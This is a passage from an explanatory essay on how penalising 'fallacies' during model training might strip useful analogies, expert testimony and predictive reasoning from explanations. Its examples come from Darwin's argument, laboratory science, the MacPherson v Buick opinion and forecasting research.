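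- **Disguise:** whether the answer relies on a source without naming it. One way to test this is to include in the prompt a pharmacist's warning about two invented medicines. If the model repeats the warning but leaves out the pharmacist, the claim can only have come from her.

It would also be worth asking each copy outright for an analogy, to see whether it has lost the ability or only the habit.

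The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the copy without a penalty uses an analogy in 40% of the answers where one would be best, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 30%. With an 80% chance of detecting it, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference, each copy has to write

n = [ 1.96 · √(2 · 0.35 · 0.65) + 0.84 · √(0.4 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.7) ]² / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356

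independent answers. Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance, and 0.35 is the average of the two rates. For three forms of argument and four copies, that makes 4,272 answers to label. A fall from 40% to 5%, as in the previous section's example of a model that couldn't predict the flags, would show up with about 22 answers per copy. A fall to 33%, as in the case where it could, would take about 742.

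This calculation requires independent answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so 356 answers to 50 prompts would carry less information than answers to 356 different prompts. Training results also vary by chance from run to run. With only one copy of the model trained at each penalty, the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the checker or from chance. They would need to train several copies at each penalty and compare the averages.

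This experiment is feasible, at least for a small model. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth trained each version of their 8-billion-parameter model in 72 hours on four A100 GPUs. At that rate, training three copies for each of the four conditions would take 36 days on the same GPUs. Finding specialists to choose the prompts and judge thousands of answers would probably be harder.

If analogies became rarer under the strict checker but not under the more accurate one or the random penalties, the strict checker's false alarms would be the likely cause. If they became rarer under both checkers, the result would be harder to interpret. The measurements taken before training would help by showing whether the more accurate checker still flagged good analogies more often than other good arguments.

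## What would scientific explanations lose?

Without that experiment, the best guide to what a model might stop saying is what scientists themselves do with these arguments.

### Darwin and the pigeon breeders

The case that Darwin, in *The Origin of Species*, made for natural selection in 1859 starts from farmers and pigeon fanciers. In outline, it runs:

1. Breeders keep the animals whose traits they like and breed from those, and over the generations this produces new varieties.
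2. In the wild, more animals are born than can survive, and any that have an advantage are likelier to live and have young. The struggle for existence therefore favours some traits as steadily as a breeder does.
3. So it can produce new varieties too.
4. Natural selection has had far more time than any breeder, and it acts on internal organs as well as on visible traits. A stronger cause of the same kind should have a larger effect, so it could produce new species.

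In *An Analysis of Darwin's Argument by Analogy*, White, Hodge and Radick (2021) read the opening steps of Darwin's argument as using breeding to model the struggle for existence. In their book, *Darwin's Argument by Analogy*, the last step rests on a proportion: natural selection is to artificial selection as new wild varieties are to new domestic ones.

Many of Darwin's contemporaries thought the comparison counted against him. Gibson (2025), in *Conceptual Revision*, describes three differences that troubled them and what Darwin had to argue in reply.

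- **Nobody controls mating in the wild.** Breeders stop their best animals from mating with the rest. Darwin replied that people who give no thought to breeding still keep their most useful animals alive through a famine, and that those animals then leave more young. This slowly changes the breed without any control over mating.
- **No breeder had ever made a new species.** This suggested that animals can vary only so far. Darwin thought the limit lay in the breeders, who can select only what they can see. He knew how much depended on this. Next to a passage in which the geologist Charles Lyell asserted such limits, he wrote "if this is true, adios theory".
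- **The process needs an immense stretch of time, with conditions changing slowly.** Here Darwin relied on Lyell's geology, and he admitted that anyone who rejected it would be right to reject his theory.

A checker that used the "weak analogy" definition from FALLACIES, which covers comparisons between things more unlike than alike, might well flag Darwin's analogy between breeding and natural selection. Darwin lists many differences between the two, including that a breeder feeds long-beaked and short-beaked pigeons the same food. Creationists still object that breeding is intelligent design and nothing like natural selection, according to *Artificial selection is not Intelligent Design* (The Panda's Thumb, 2024). But a difference matters, as on Bartha's account, only if it would stop selection from working, and Darwin's replies address that question.

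However, Gibson argues that the analogy supported the theory only once Darwin had established those three further points, so critics who found the comparison weak on its own had a good case.

Some philosophers would say that science would lose little if nobody argued from analogy. *Taking Analogical Inference Seriously* (online 2023) quotes Ronald Giere, who asked whether analogies play any role in justifying a new theory and answered with an emphatic "No". If Giere is right, a model that avoided analogies would lose some teaching aids but no evidence. Darwin's use of analogy is difficult to square with this view. According to White and his co-authors in *Darwin's Analogical Theorising before the Origin* (2021), Darwin thought of his analogy after he had arrived at his theory, and he used it to support the theory. He couldn't watch a species form, so he argued from a similar process that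 people could observe.

The analogy supported only part of Darwin's argument, however. *The 'One Long Argument' of the Origin* (2021), by the same authors, distinguishes between showing that a cause exists, that it is powerful enough to produce the effect, and that it did produce it. The analogy with breeding helps most in showing that selection is powerful enough, but it can't show that selection produced the species alive today.

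### Analogies in the laboratory

Darwin's analogy is famous and unusually ambitious, but scientists also use analogies in their everyday work. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings. *How scientists think* reports on 16 of these meetings, in which the scientists used 99 analogies, or about six per meeting. Dunbar counted only comparisons that explained something or applied a feature of one thing to another, and left out simple remarks that two things were alike.

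All but two of the analogies came from biology. In 40, both halves of the comparison concerned the same organism, and in 57 they concerned different organisms. In one of the two exceptions, a scientist compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare.

The scientists used 45 of the analogies to explain something (usually a point of method), 23 to form a hypothesis, 21 to design an experiment and 10 to fix one that had gone wrong. When forming hypotheses, they tended to draw analogies to other organisms. A scientist who wants to know what a gene in the malaria parasite does can search a database for genes with a similar sequence. If the search finds a clam gene whose function is known, the malaria gene may have the same function. Of the 57 comparisons between organisms, 31 came from matching genes in this way.

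This is an argument from analogy with a decent causal basis, and a research assistant that avoided such arguments would be worse at suggesting what to test next. The loss could also be hard to notice. When Dunbar interviewed the scientists after meetings, they rarely remembered the analogies they had used, and he expects that many are never written in the notebooks. Comparing a model's finished papers with human ones might therefore reveal no difference, even if the model had stopped making the analogies that lead to new experiments.

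Dunbar counted how often scientists used analogies but didn't check how often the analogies were right. He did find that colleagues often correct one another. In one talk, a researcher drew 11 general conclusions from his data on HIV, and the others narrowed, widened, replaced or threw out seven of them. Scientists in a laboratory can risk shaky inferences because somebody will usually challenge them.

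### Results that nobody can check alone

Scientists also rely on one another for results they could never check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives the example of a 99-author physics paper on charmed particles, which are subatomic and very short-lived. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then split into five regional groups to go through more than two million pictures, and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data.

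No single physicist could have done all this, and a physicist who tried would have finished long after the result was out of date. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper, so each believes the result partly because others vouch for their own share of the work. As Hardwig puts it, one person has good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe the claim. He adds that most footnotes citing other research are also appeals to authority.

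Hardwig doesn't count an expert's word as evidence for the claim itself, because the case for a claim gets no stronger when one more person hears that an expert has evidence for it. But on Hahn and colleagues' Bayesian account, the expert's word is evidence for the listener. Both accounts allow that believing the expert can be rational. Under CoCoLoFa's definition, by contrast, a physicist who accepts a colleague's measurement on her word alone commits a fallacy.

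He concludes that a layperson should usually defer to experts instead of making up his own mind, but can reasonably refuse if the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These objections matter more when a layperson raises them, because another expert can test the argument directly.

Singh's improved classifier wrongly flagged some objections of this kind, such as asking who had funded a study, as personal attacks. A model trained against a checker that flagged both expert testimony and doubts about experts might not tell a patient what the specialists think or mention that a drug company pays them.

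Mathematicians can in principle check everything for themselves, but they disagree about whether they may take results on trust. Aberdein (2020), in *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice*, quotes a mathematician who describes a "schism" in the field between those who think that nobody should use a result without having understood its entire proof and those who disagree.

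Meeting the strict standard would take a lot of work. In *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) quote Thomas Hales on a fundamental theorem whose proof ran to 1,728 pages in preprint. Hales said he would have considered himself very fortunate to work through it in a year.

But the strict side also has a point, because peer review is a weaker guarantee than outsiders may assume. Geist and colleagues sent questions to 27 journal editors and got 13 replies. Of the 11 who said how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted only some proofs checked that way. On average, the editors thought about 52% of referees checked correctness well. This is a small survey of opinions, but it gives little reason to treat publication as proof that a result is correct.

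*The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) reports that many mathematicians will rely on a result if several experts say they have checked it. It defends the practice by arguing that different experts check a proof in different ways and so catch different mistakes. If a model left out who had checked a proof, its readers could not tell whether the proof met this standard.

### Predictions that come true

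Suppose a team suspects that a certain gene helps a parasite enter blood cells. If it does, parasites without the gene should enter fewer cells. The team removes the gene, and the parasites do enter fewer cells. As with the plumber's water meter, this supports the hypothesis without proving it, because losing the gene may have weakened the parasite in some more general way.

A checker that tests whether the premises entail the conclusion, as one of the methods tested by Pan and colleagues does, should flag this argument. If the parasites had entered as many cells as before, the same checker should have accepted the conclusion that the gene does *not* help them. If the strict standard were applied literally, a model could explain how scientists rule out hypotheses but not how they come to accept them.

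Researchers need to reason both from hypotheses to predictions and from results back to hypotheses. In four meetings of one laboratory, Dunbar and Lisa Baker counted 22 results that the scientists had predicted, 18 that surprised them, and 30 from experiments without a prediction. Ten of the surprises differed from the scientists' expectations in kind, not just in size, and eight of those led to new hypotheses. The scientists ignored some surprises, mainly early in a project when only a minor assumption was at stake.

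### A vaccine explained twice

Here is a short answer to the question of why doctors consider a vaccine safe. The vaccine and all its numbers are invented.

1. A vaccine is like a fire drill. It lets the immune system practise on a harmless piece of the virus, so that it can respond faster to the real thing.
2. If this vaccine is safe, vaccinated people should fall seriously ill about as often as people who get a dummy injection. In a trial with 15,000 adults in each group, 90 of the vaccinated and 93 of the others fell seriously ill within six months. So the vaccine probably causes little serious illness.
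3. The medicines regulator, whose staff examined the full trial records, has also judged it safe.
4. Each winter the virus puts about 1 in 200 unvaccinated adults in hospital, so for most adults having the vaccine is the safer choice.

All four steps are reasonable, but a strict checker could object to each. The objections in the table are based on definitions and methods described earlier, not on a test of any checker.

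| Step | Possible objection | What the reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire drill | Weak analogy: vaccines and fire drills differ in most ways | A picture of why a harmless piece of virus is useful |
| Similar illness rates | The premises don't entail the conclusion | The reason for comparing the two groups |
| Regulator's judgment | Appeal to authority, if the checker reads the sentence by itself | A source to look up, and to question |
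| Risk from the virus | Appeal to fear | The risk of *not* having the vaccine |

A model that had learned to avoid these steps might write this instead:

> The vaccine contains a harmless piece of a virus, and the immune system responds to it. In a trial with 15,000 adults in each group, 90 of the vaccinated and 93 of the others fell seriously ill within six months. The vaccine is safe for most adults.

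This version is shorter, and it has no obvious fallacy because it contains hardly any argument. Its claim is also stronger, since "probably causes little serious illness" has become "is safe". A worried reader could think the vaccine caused the 90 illnesses, because nothing explains that the two groups should be about equal if the vaccine is harmless.

The second version keeps the trial figures, so a reader who knows some statistics can still estimate how large a risk they leave open. The difference in illnesses between the groups has a standard error of about √(90 + 93), or 13.5. The vaccinated group had three fewer illnesses, but the data are compatible with up to about −3 + 1.96 × 13.5 ≈ 24 extra ones, or roughly 1 for every 640 vaccinated people. So the trial can't rule out a fairly rare harm. In the first version, the reader can compare that worst case with the 1 in 200 whom the virus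 puts in hospital, and see that the vaccine is still the better choice if it prevents most of those cases. The second version gives no figure to compare it with. If the model had dropped the trial figures too, the reader would have had to take its conclusion on trust.

### When comparisons and names mislead

Comparing a vaccine to a harmless fire drill could mislead a reader who took the comparison too far, because a vaccine can occasionally cause a serious reaction. Darwin had a similar problem when he wrote about nature as though it were a person choosing. The variants collected by Darwin Online show that from 1861 he added an apology for personifying it.

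Experiments suggest that the same analogy can help with one question and hurt with another. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983), the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner gave students problems about simple electric circuits. Students who pictured the current as flowing water tended to do better on problems about combining batteries. Those who pictured a crowd passing through gates tended to do better on problems about combining resistors, perhaps because a second gate beside the first obviously lets more people through. The students came up with these pictures themselves, so other differences between the students may explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that a checker can't assess an analogy without considering what the reader is trying to understand.

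An expert's name can mislead too, even among people trained to demand proof. Aberdein describes an experiment in which Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos showed students and research mathematicians an informal argument that the decimal digits of π include a run of a million sevens. Only some participants saw the name of its author, the prominent mathematician Tim Gowers. Both students and researchers found the argument more persuasive with the name, and the difference was statistically significant among the researchers. Their response may be reasonable. One participant reasoned that Gowers would have mentioned any contrary evidence he knew of. But a famous name can also replace checking. One editor surveyed by Geist and colleagues said that almost nothing needs checking when, for example, the author is well known.

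At worst, appeals to authority lead everyone to trust a result that nobody has established. Mathematicians use some "folk theorems" that have no clear source in the literature, and Aberdein reports the philosopher Don Fallis's worry that everyone may be convinced such a theorem is provable although no one has worked through the details. Hardwig himself says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. A penalty would improve a model's explanations if it made the model look for that person, but if it only made the model delete "experts agree", the claim would be as poorly supported as before.

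## What would legal explanations lose?

In law, a chain of appeals to authority can end with a decision, whereas in science it has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Suppose a country's highest court has ruled that landlords may not forbid cats. A lower court then has to let a tenant keep her cat, even if its judge finds the ruling badly reasoned. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah as saying that the whole idea of precedent is that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Hahn and colleagues' Bayesian account doesn't cover this case, because it treats a source's word as evidence that a claim is true, whereas the court's ruling is part of what *makes* it true that the tenant may keep her cat. Read literally, CoCoLoFa's definition of appeal to authority would make every use of a binding precedent a fallacy.

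Precedent also needs analogy, because the facts of a new case differ from those of earlier ones. When the earlier cases support more than one answer, judges turn to considerations such as justice and policy, which often means asking what consequences each possible rule would have. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that a judge has to give judgment even when the law has a gap. Judges and juries must also decide what happened, and for that they depend heavily on witnesses.

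### A wooden wheel

Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wheel made of bad wood crumbled. He sued Buick for negligence. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. But MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, and under the general rule, known as privity, a careless manufacturer was liable only to its own buyer.

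Cardozo (1916) wrote the opinion in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* for New York's highest court, which ruled for MacPherson. He began with the court's earlier cases, in which someone other than the buyer had been harmed.

| Product | Liable to the injured person? | What Cardozo stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Poison with a false label | Yes | It was likely to injure anyone who got it |
| Balance wheel for a circular saw | No | The buyer knew of the defect, and the wheel lasted five years |
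| Steam boiler | No | The buyer had tested it |
| Painters' scaffold | Yes | The builder knew that workmen would use it |
| Coffee urn | Yes | It could endanger many people if badly made |

Buick argued that the exceptions to privity covered only things meant to injure or destroy, such as poisons and explosives. Cardozo replied that nobody thinks of a scaffold or a coffee urn in that way. He drew a broader principle from the cases, that a manufacturer owes care to people other than the buyer if it knows they will use the product without testing it again and the product will almost certainly endanger people when carelessly made. Buick had designed the car to go 50 miles an hour, given it three seats and sold it to a dealer who meant to resell it.

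Cardozo cited legal textbooks in support, along with Lord Esher, an English judge who had stated a similar duty in 1883. Cardozo admitted that Lord Esher's colleagues hadn't fully agreed and that the statement might not be accurate English law. He also compared manufacturers with landlords. A landlord who lets a tumbledown house is not normally liable to the tenant's guests, since he can expect the tenant to repair it. But if he lets a building for immediate use as a place of public entertainment, he can foresee injuries to the public and so has a duty to them.

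The opinion reasons from consequences twice. It bases the manufacturer's duty on harm that the manufacturer could foresee. Cardozo also considered the effect of the rule Buick argued for, which would have protected only the dealer, the one person who almost certainly wouldn't use the car.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett used the same forms of argument in his dissent. He argued that a car with a bad wheel going eight miles an hour, as MacPherson's was, is no more dangerous than a carriage at that speed, and carriage makers were not liable to strangers. He cited Thomas Cooley, a respected American legal writer, and *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case of 1842 about a mail coach that broke down and injured its driver. Lord Abinger had warned there that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by, with "absurd and outrageous consequences" to which he could see no limit.

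Lord Abinger's warning is a slippery slope argument, and it partly came true. A legal handbook quoted in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) credits Cardozo with having "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases". That doesn't settle whether the result was absurd. Cardozo had already tried to limit how far liability would extend, by requiring that the danger be probable and by leaving open whether makers of component parts would be liable.

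### What a strict checker would leave

Nobody appears to have run a fallacy checker on this opinion, but some objections are easy to predict from the definitions described earlier. Cars and coffee urns are more unlike than alike, so the comparison fits the "weak analogy" label in FALLACIES. Lord Esher, the textbooks and the court's own precedents could all count as appeals to authority. The argument about the dealer rejects a claim about the law because its result would be silly, which is much like the couple's reason for rejecting the surveyor's report. But the couple's preferences don't affect whether the house sinks, while courts have some say in what the law is, so a bad result can be a reason against a rule.

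Without these steps, the opinion says roughly that a car with weak wheels is likely to hurt people, that Buick knew the dealer would resell it, that an inspection could have found the defect, and that Buick therefore owed MacPherson a duty of care. This version keeps all the facts, but Bartlett accepted that the wheel was defective and that a dealer had resold the car, and still thought Buick should win. The two judges disagreed mainly about the law, and the shortened version gives no reason to prefer Cardozo's view of it.

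A model could satisfy even a checker that demands logical validity by stating Cardozo's principle as a premise and deducing the result, without citing any cases. The reader then couldn't tell whether the premise was the law of New York or the model's own idea of fairness. This is a worse loss than in the vaccine example, where the explanation kept the trial figures, because the cases are the evidence for what the law is.

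### Does the analogy do any work?

Edward Levi used this line of cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948) to show how judges develop the law. On his account, a judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule that the earlier one stands for, and applies it to the new one. The rule changes in the process. The category of dangerous things began with objects like poison and grew case by case to include ordinary ones like urns, until the old label excluded so little that the court replaced it. But Cardozo described the same history as one principle applied to new things.

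Levi's account leaves open how the judge knows which likeness matters. Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, divides legal analogy into five steps, and says the hardest is to find the principle that explains why the law treated the first case as it did. Critics focus on this step. Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings*, calls analogical reasoning in law "a fantasy". The critics worry that likeness alone can't settle whether to compare a car to a coffee urn or a carriage, since it resembles each in some ways. The judge needs a principle to decide, and once she has one, she can apply it to the car directly, without the analogy.

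Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, reply that the perception of likeness comes first. It draws on knowledge, training and experience, so a lawyer sees similarities that a layperson would miss, which distinguishes analogy from simply laying down a rule. Weinreb goes further in *Legal Reason* and considers reliance on analogy the distinctive feature of legal reasoning.

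If Alexander is right, a model that avoided analogies would lose less than it seems, provided it still stated the rule and cited cases as authority for it. But it would still lose something. In 1916 a New York court had to reconcile its rule with both the boiler case and the urn case, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without comparing them.

### How courts keep these arguments in check

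Lawyers have their own ways of attacking a bad analogy or a weak authority, and none of them involves banning the form.

The usual answer to an unwelcome precedent is to distinguish it by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. Cardozo noted that the defendant in *Winterbottom* had only undertaken to supply the coach and had not manufactured it. Buick relied on a case about an employer who had bought a tool for a worker and could trust the toolmaker's skill. Cardozo answered that making tools was not the employer's business, whereas making cars was Buick's. Both times, he had to explain why the difference mattered.

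Courts also rank their authorities. A precedent can bind the courts below and, less strictly, the court that set it, while decisions from elsewhere can only persuade. In 1915 a federal appeals court had refused to hold a car manufacturer liable in a very similar case, and Kentucky's court of appeals had gone the other way. Cardozo discussed both and was free to follow either. Linna and Linna list further questions that anyone citing a case has to answer, such as whether a ruling binds across different kinds of court, and whether the passage cited was needed for the decision or was only a passing remark. Disguise would therefore do particular harm in law, because readers couldn't ask these questions if a model wrote "manufacturers must take care" instead of naming the court.

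For expert witnesses, US federal courts have Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. JD Supra, a legal news site, dates its latest amendment to December 1, 2023. Under the wording in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), a qualified expert may give an opinion if the side calling the expert shows the judge that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
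- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Judges once asked whether the expert's scientific community generally accepted the principles. Now, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), they must decide for themselves whether the principles are reliable. In an explanation reproduced by Open Casebook, the committee behind the 2023 amendment complained that many courts had let experts testify without enough proof of the second and fourth requirements, and had left it to the jury to discount weak testimony.

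So a bare assertion can fail the test even when it comes from a well-qualified expert, and CoCoLoFa's requirement of other supporting evidence seems less strange in a courtroom than at the pharmacy. But the side that called the expert can answer an objection by producing the data. A checker can't determine from "the engineer testified that an inspection would have found the flaw" alone whether a judge has already examined the engineer's methods.

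### Which differences matter

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to state exactly when a difference between two cases matters. CATO, a system developed in the 1990s, describes trade secret disputes using 26 factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee, and weaker if the plaintiff took no security measures.

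*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) bases its formal definitions on these factors. A difference between the cases counts as a distinction only if it weakens the precedent for the side relying on it. Either the side that won the precedent had a helpful factor that the new case lacks, or the side that lost has a helpful factor in the new case that it lacked in the precedent.

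Suppose a bakery won a case against a rival who had bribed its baker for a recipe, and now sues a second rival, who bribed nobody. The absence of a bribe is a distinction between the two cases. If the second rival got the recipe by posing as a health inspector, the bakery can downplay the distinction, because bribery and deception both support the claim that a rival used improper means. If he bought a loaf and worked out the recipe himself, nothing in the new case supports that claim, so he can emphasise the distinction.

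A distinction is *significant* if one side can emphasise it and the other can't downplay it. Under the full definition, a fact that only weakly suggests improper means, for instance, doesn't count if the other side has a fact that bears strongly on the same point. When a factor bears on several points, it isn't significant if the other side can downplay it on any one of them.

This gives Bartha's "critical difference" a precise form, at least in one area of law where experts have already listed the facts that matter.

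### How well models compare cases

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from 2025, five of them reasoning models, on pairs of artificial cases. Each case had four factors, and each task had 253 pairs. The models received the factors as a list, along with a diagram of how they relate to broader legal points, and a program computed the correct answers.

All six models listed the distinctions perfectly. When asked whether a given distinction could be emphasised and whether it could be downplayed, the five reasoning models got both answers right from 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 92% (GPT-5) of the time. Their scores fell to between 11% and 34% when they had to find all the significant distinctions in a pair. The sixth model, a version of Qwen3 that doesn't reason first, scored 30% on the second task, where guessing would give about 25%, and zero on the third.

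The last task is harder partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The example that Zhang and colleagues discuss has four distinctions to judge. The reasoning version of Qwen3 judged single distinctions correctly 79% of the time, so if its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right about 39% of the time (0.79⁴). It scored 34%. The same calculation gives about 72% for GPT-5, but no model scored above 34%, so GPT-5 seems to have had further difficulty combining the steps.

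Longer answers were not reliably better. On the middle task, GPT-5 wrote about 45% more reasoning text when it was wrong than when it was right.

These were artificial cases with the facts already sorted, so the scores don't show how well the models would handle a real opinion. Newer models may also do much better. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, studied the earlier step of recognising factors in a written story. The simple classifiers they trained on the internal states of three small models detected all 26 factors almost perfectly in short, machine-written passages. But a classifier using only words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result doesn't show that the models represent a factor separately from its usual wording.

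How much a fallacy penalty harmed legal explanations would depend on which part of the comparison it removed. If a model stopped listing the differences between cases, lawyers would lose something that even the 2025 models did reliably in this test. Losing its judgments about which differences are decisive would be a smaller loss, because those models often got them wrong and a careful lawyer would have had to redo them anyway. A checker that removed only the wrong judgments would be useful, but it would have to work out for itself which distinctions are significant, and a checker built on one of these models would probably make many of the same mistakes.

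## What would forecasts lose?

Usually, nothing anyone knows today guarantees that a parliament will ratify a treaty this year, or that it won't. A checker that requires premises to entail their conclusion would therefore object to almost any argument for either forecast. Occasionally a forecaster can deduce the answer. If the constitution requires a referendum first, and the earliest lawful date for one is next spring, parliament can't lawfully ratify the treaty before then.

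### Starting from similar cases

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases they judge similar to the new one. Suppose parliaments ratified 12 of 40 comparable treaties within a year of signing. A forecaster who knows little else can start at 30% and adjust for whatever is unusual about the new treaty. This is an argument from analogy that uses 40 cases instead of one.

The Brier score measures how well such a forecast does. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

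p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for missing the true probability. If the true probability is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.21. A forecaster who rejects the comparison on the grounds that every treaty is unique, and says 50%, can expect 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25.

The 30% estimate may be wrong. With forty cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, even if the new treaty is just like the old ones. But 30% is still a better forecast than 50% as long as the true probability is below 40%.

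The choice of reference class can matter more than the margin of error. Suppose ten of the 40 treaties were trade agreements, parliaments ratified six of those, and the new treaty is also a trade agreement. Whether the forecaster should start at 60% instead depends on how far to trust ten cases and whether there is a reason trade agreements pass more easily. Bartha's question about relevant differences applies here too, but readers can raise it only if the forecaster says which cases were counted.

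A strict checker might call the comparison a weak analogy or a faulty generalisation. A model that has learned to avoid these flags might write: "The treaty faces opposition in the upper house, so its chance of ratification this year is about 30%." The forecast is the same, but a reader can no longer see where the number came from.

Some prompts for forecasting models ask for this kind of comparison. One in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tells the model to start with similar past events and base its first estimate on how often they occurred. A developer who used that prompt in training alongside a strict fallacy penalty would penalize the model for making the kind of argument the prompt asks for.

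### What accurate forecasters write

Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored a forecasting tournament on world politics. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 55,463 of the explanations that entrants wrote for their forecasts. Half of the explanations were no longer than 35 words. GPT-4o scored each one for 60 patterns of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance. They combined the scores into a single number, which they fitted with some questions or forecasters left out, and tested how well it predicted accuracy for those left out.

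The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in accuracy that the score accounts for, about 4% and 26%. The correlation for single forecasts is low partly because of luck, since an event that an excellent forecast puts at 10% still happens one time in ten, which makes the forecast look bad.

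The evidence is clearest for reference classes. Scores from an older program that detects them from the words in an explanation had a correlation of 0.28 with forecasters' accuracy, the highest of more than a hundred older measures. The table shows the weights of some of GPT-4o's patterns in the combined score. A weight is the change in predicted accuracy when a pattern's score rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The method gives a weight of zero to patterns that add little to the prediction beyond the others. The two columns measure accuracy on different scales, so comparisons between them mean little.

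| What the explanation does | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores past events and precedents | 0 | −0.027 |
| Uses past cases or statistics | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Draws an analogy to another event or question | 0 | 0 |
| Relies on a statement by a perceived expert | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with a teammate's point | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Names a cause that will drive the outcome | −0.003 | −0.010 |
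| Sets out several possible futures | 0 | 0 |
| Considers how people will respond to events | 0 | 0 |
| Expresses near-certainty | −0.019 | 0 |

Forecasters who ignored precedents tended to be less accurate. Using past cases or statistics gets hardly any separate weight, perhaps because it is largely the opposite of ignoring precedents.

The study offers little evidence that a single analogy or expert statement improves a forecast. A weight of zero doesn't make them useless, since they may overlap with other patterns. GPT-4o also counted any "perceived expert or authority", so the pattern doesn't separate good sources from poor ones. Under 1% of explanations questioned a source, so the researchers dropped that pattern from the analysis and couldn't test whether it helps.

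Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the explanations, while only 19% used past cases or statistics. Causal reasoning has a slightly negative weight, although on its own it did not correlate negatively with accuracy. Forecasters of all abilities can usually think of a cause, so the presence of one in an explanation is little help in deciding whether to trust the forecast.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) gives similar evidence about past events and sources from another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. It compared the site's 500 most accurate forecasters with its 500 least accurate. The more accurate group used more words about the past, such as "ago", and fewer about the present and future, such as "now" and "soon". They also quoted outside sources more often. The difference in words about the past was statistically significant by itself (p < 0.01)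 but not after correcting for testing 30 measures at once. The other two differences remained significant.

Counting words is a crude way to find reference classes, because "ago" could come from a story about a single negotiation. But the words themselves matter for a fallacy penalty. "According to" and "based on", which introduce a source or evidence, were among the phrases that best identified skilled forecasters in Zong and colleagues' model. Singh's first classifier seems to have treated "studies", which also introduces evidence, as a sign of a fallacy.

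### Writing the analogies down

Analogies look more useful in an experiment on conflicts than they do in the tournament. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, had experts list past situations similar to a current conflict, rate how similar each was, and match its outcome to one of the current conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator, rather than the expert, then derives the forecast from these answers.

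Across eight conflicts, these forecasts were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts using unaided judgment. Green and Armstrong describe the 32% as little better than chance. Their summary of the results doesn't give a figure for chance, but in a related study they published in 2011, guessing would have been right 28% of the time, according to Wharton Magazine. The best results, 60%, came from experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may simply have known more about conflicts of that kind.

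The unaided experts could presumably use analogies too, since people often do when they forecast. So the experiment mostly tests the effect of having experts state and rate their analogies, and having somebody else turn them into a forecast. If this works for the same reasons in a language model, a model that still used analogies but stopped writing them down could lose much of the benefit.

### Borrowed estimates

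Testimony in forecasting is often a number, such as an expert's estimate, a crowd's average or the price on a betting market. Karvetski and colleagues provide some evidence on crowds. They compared each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people, and found that 43% beat the median, 48% did worse and the rest tied. On average, the individual forecasts had a Brier score about 0.04 worse than the median's, coincidentally the same amount the treaty forecaster lost by refusing the comparison.

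So the average entrant would have done better to copy the crowd, even though "Most forecasters say 20%, so I will too" looks like an appeal to popularity. Copying works only while enough other people do their own research, because copiers add no information. A market price pools many people's judgments in a similar way, though the study did not test one.

Explanations that agreed with a teammate also have one of the largest positive weights in the table. That might be because listening to others improves forecasts, or because the people on teams were already better forecasters.

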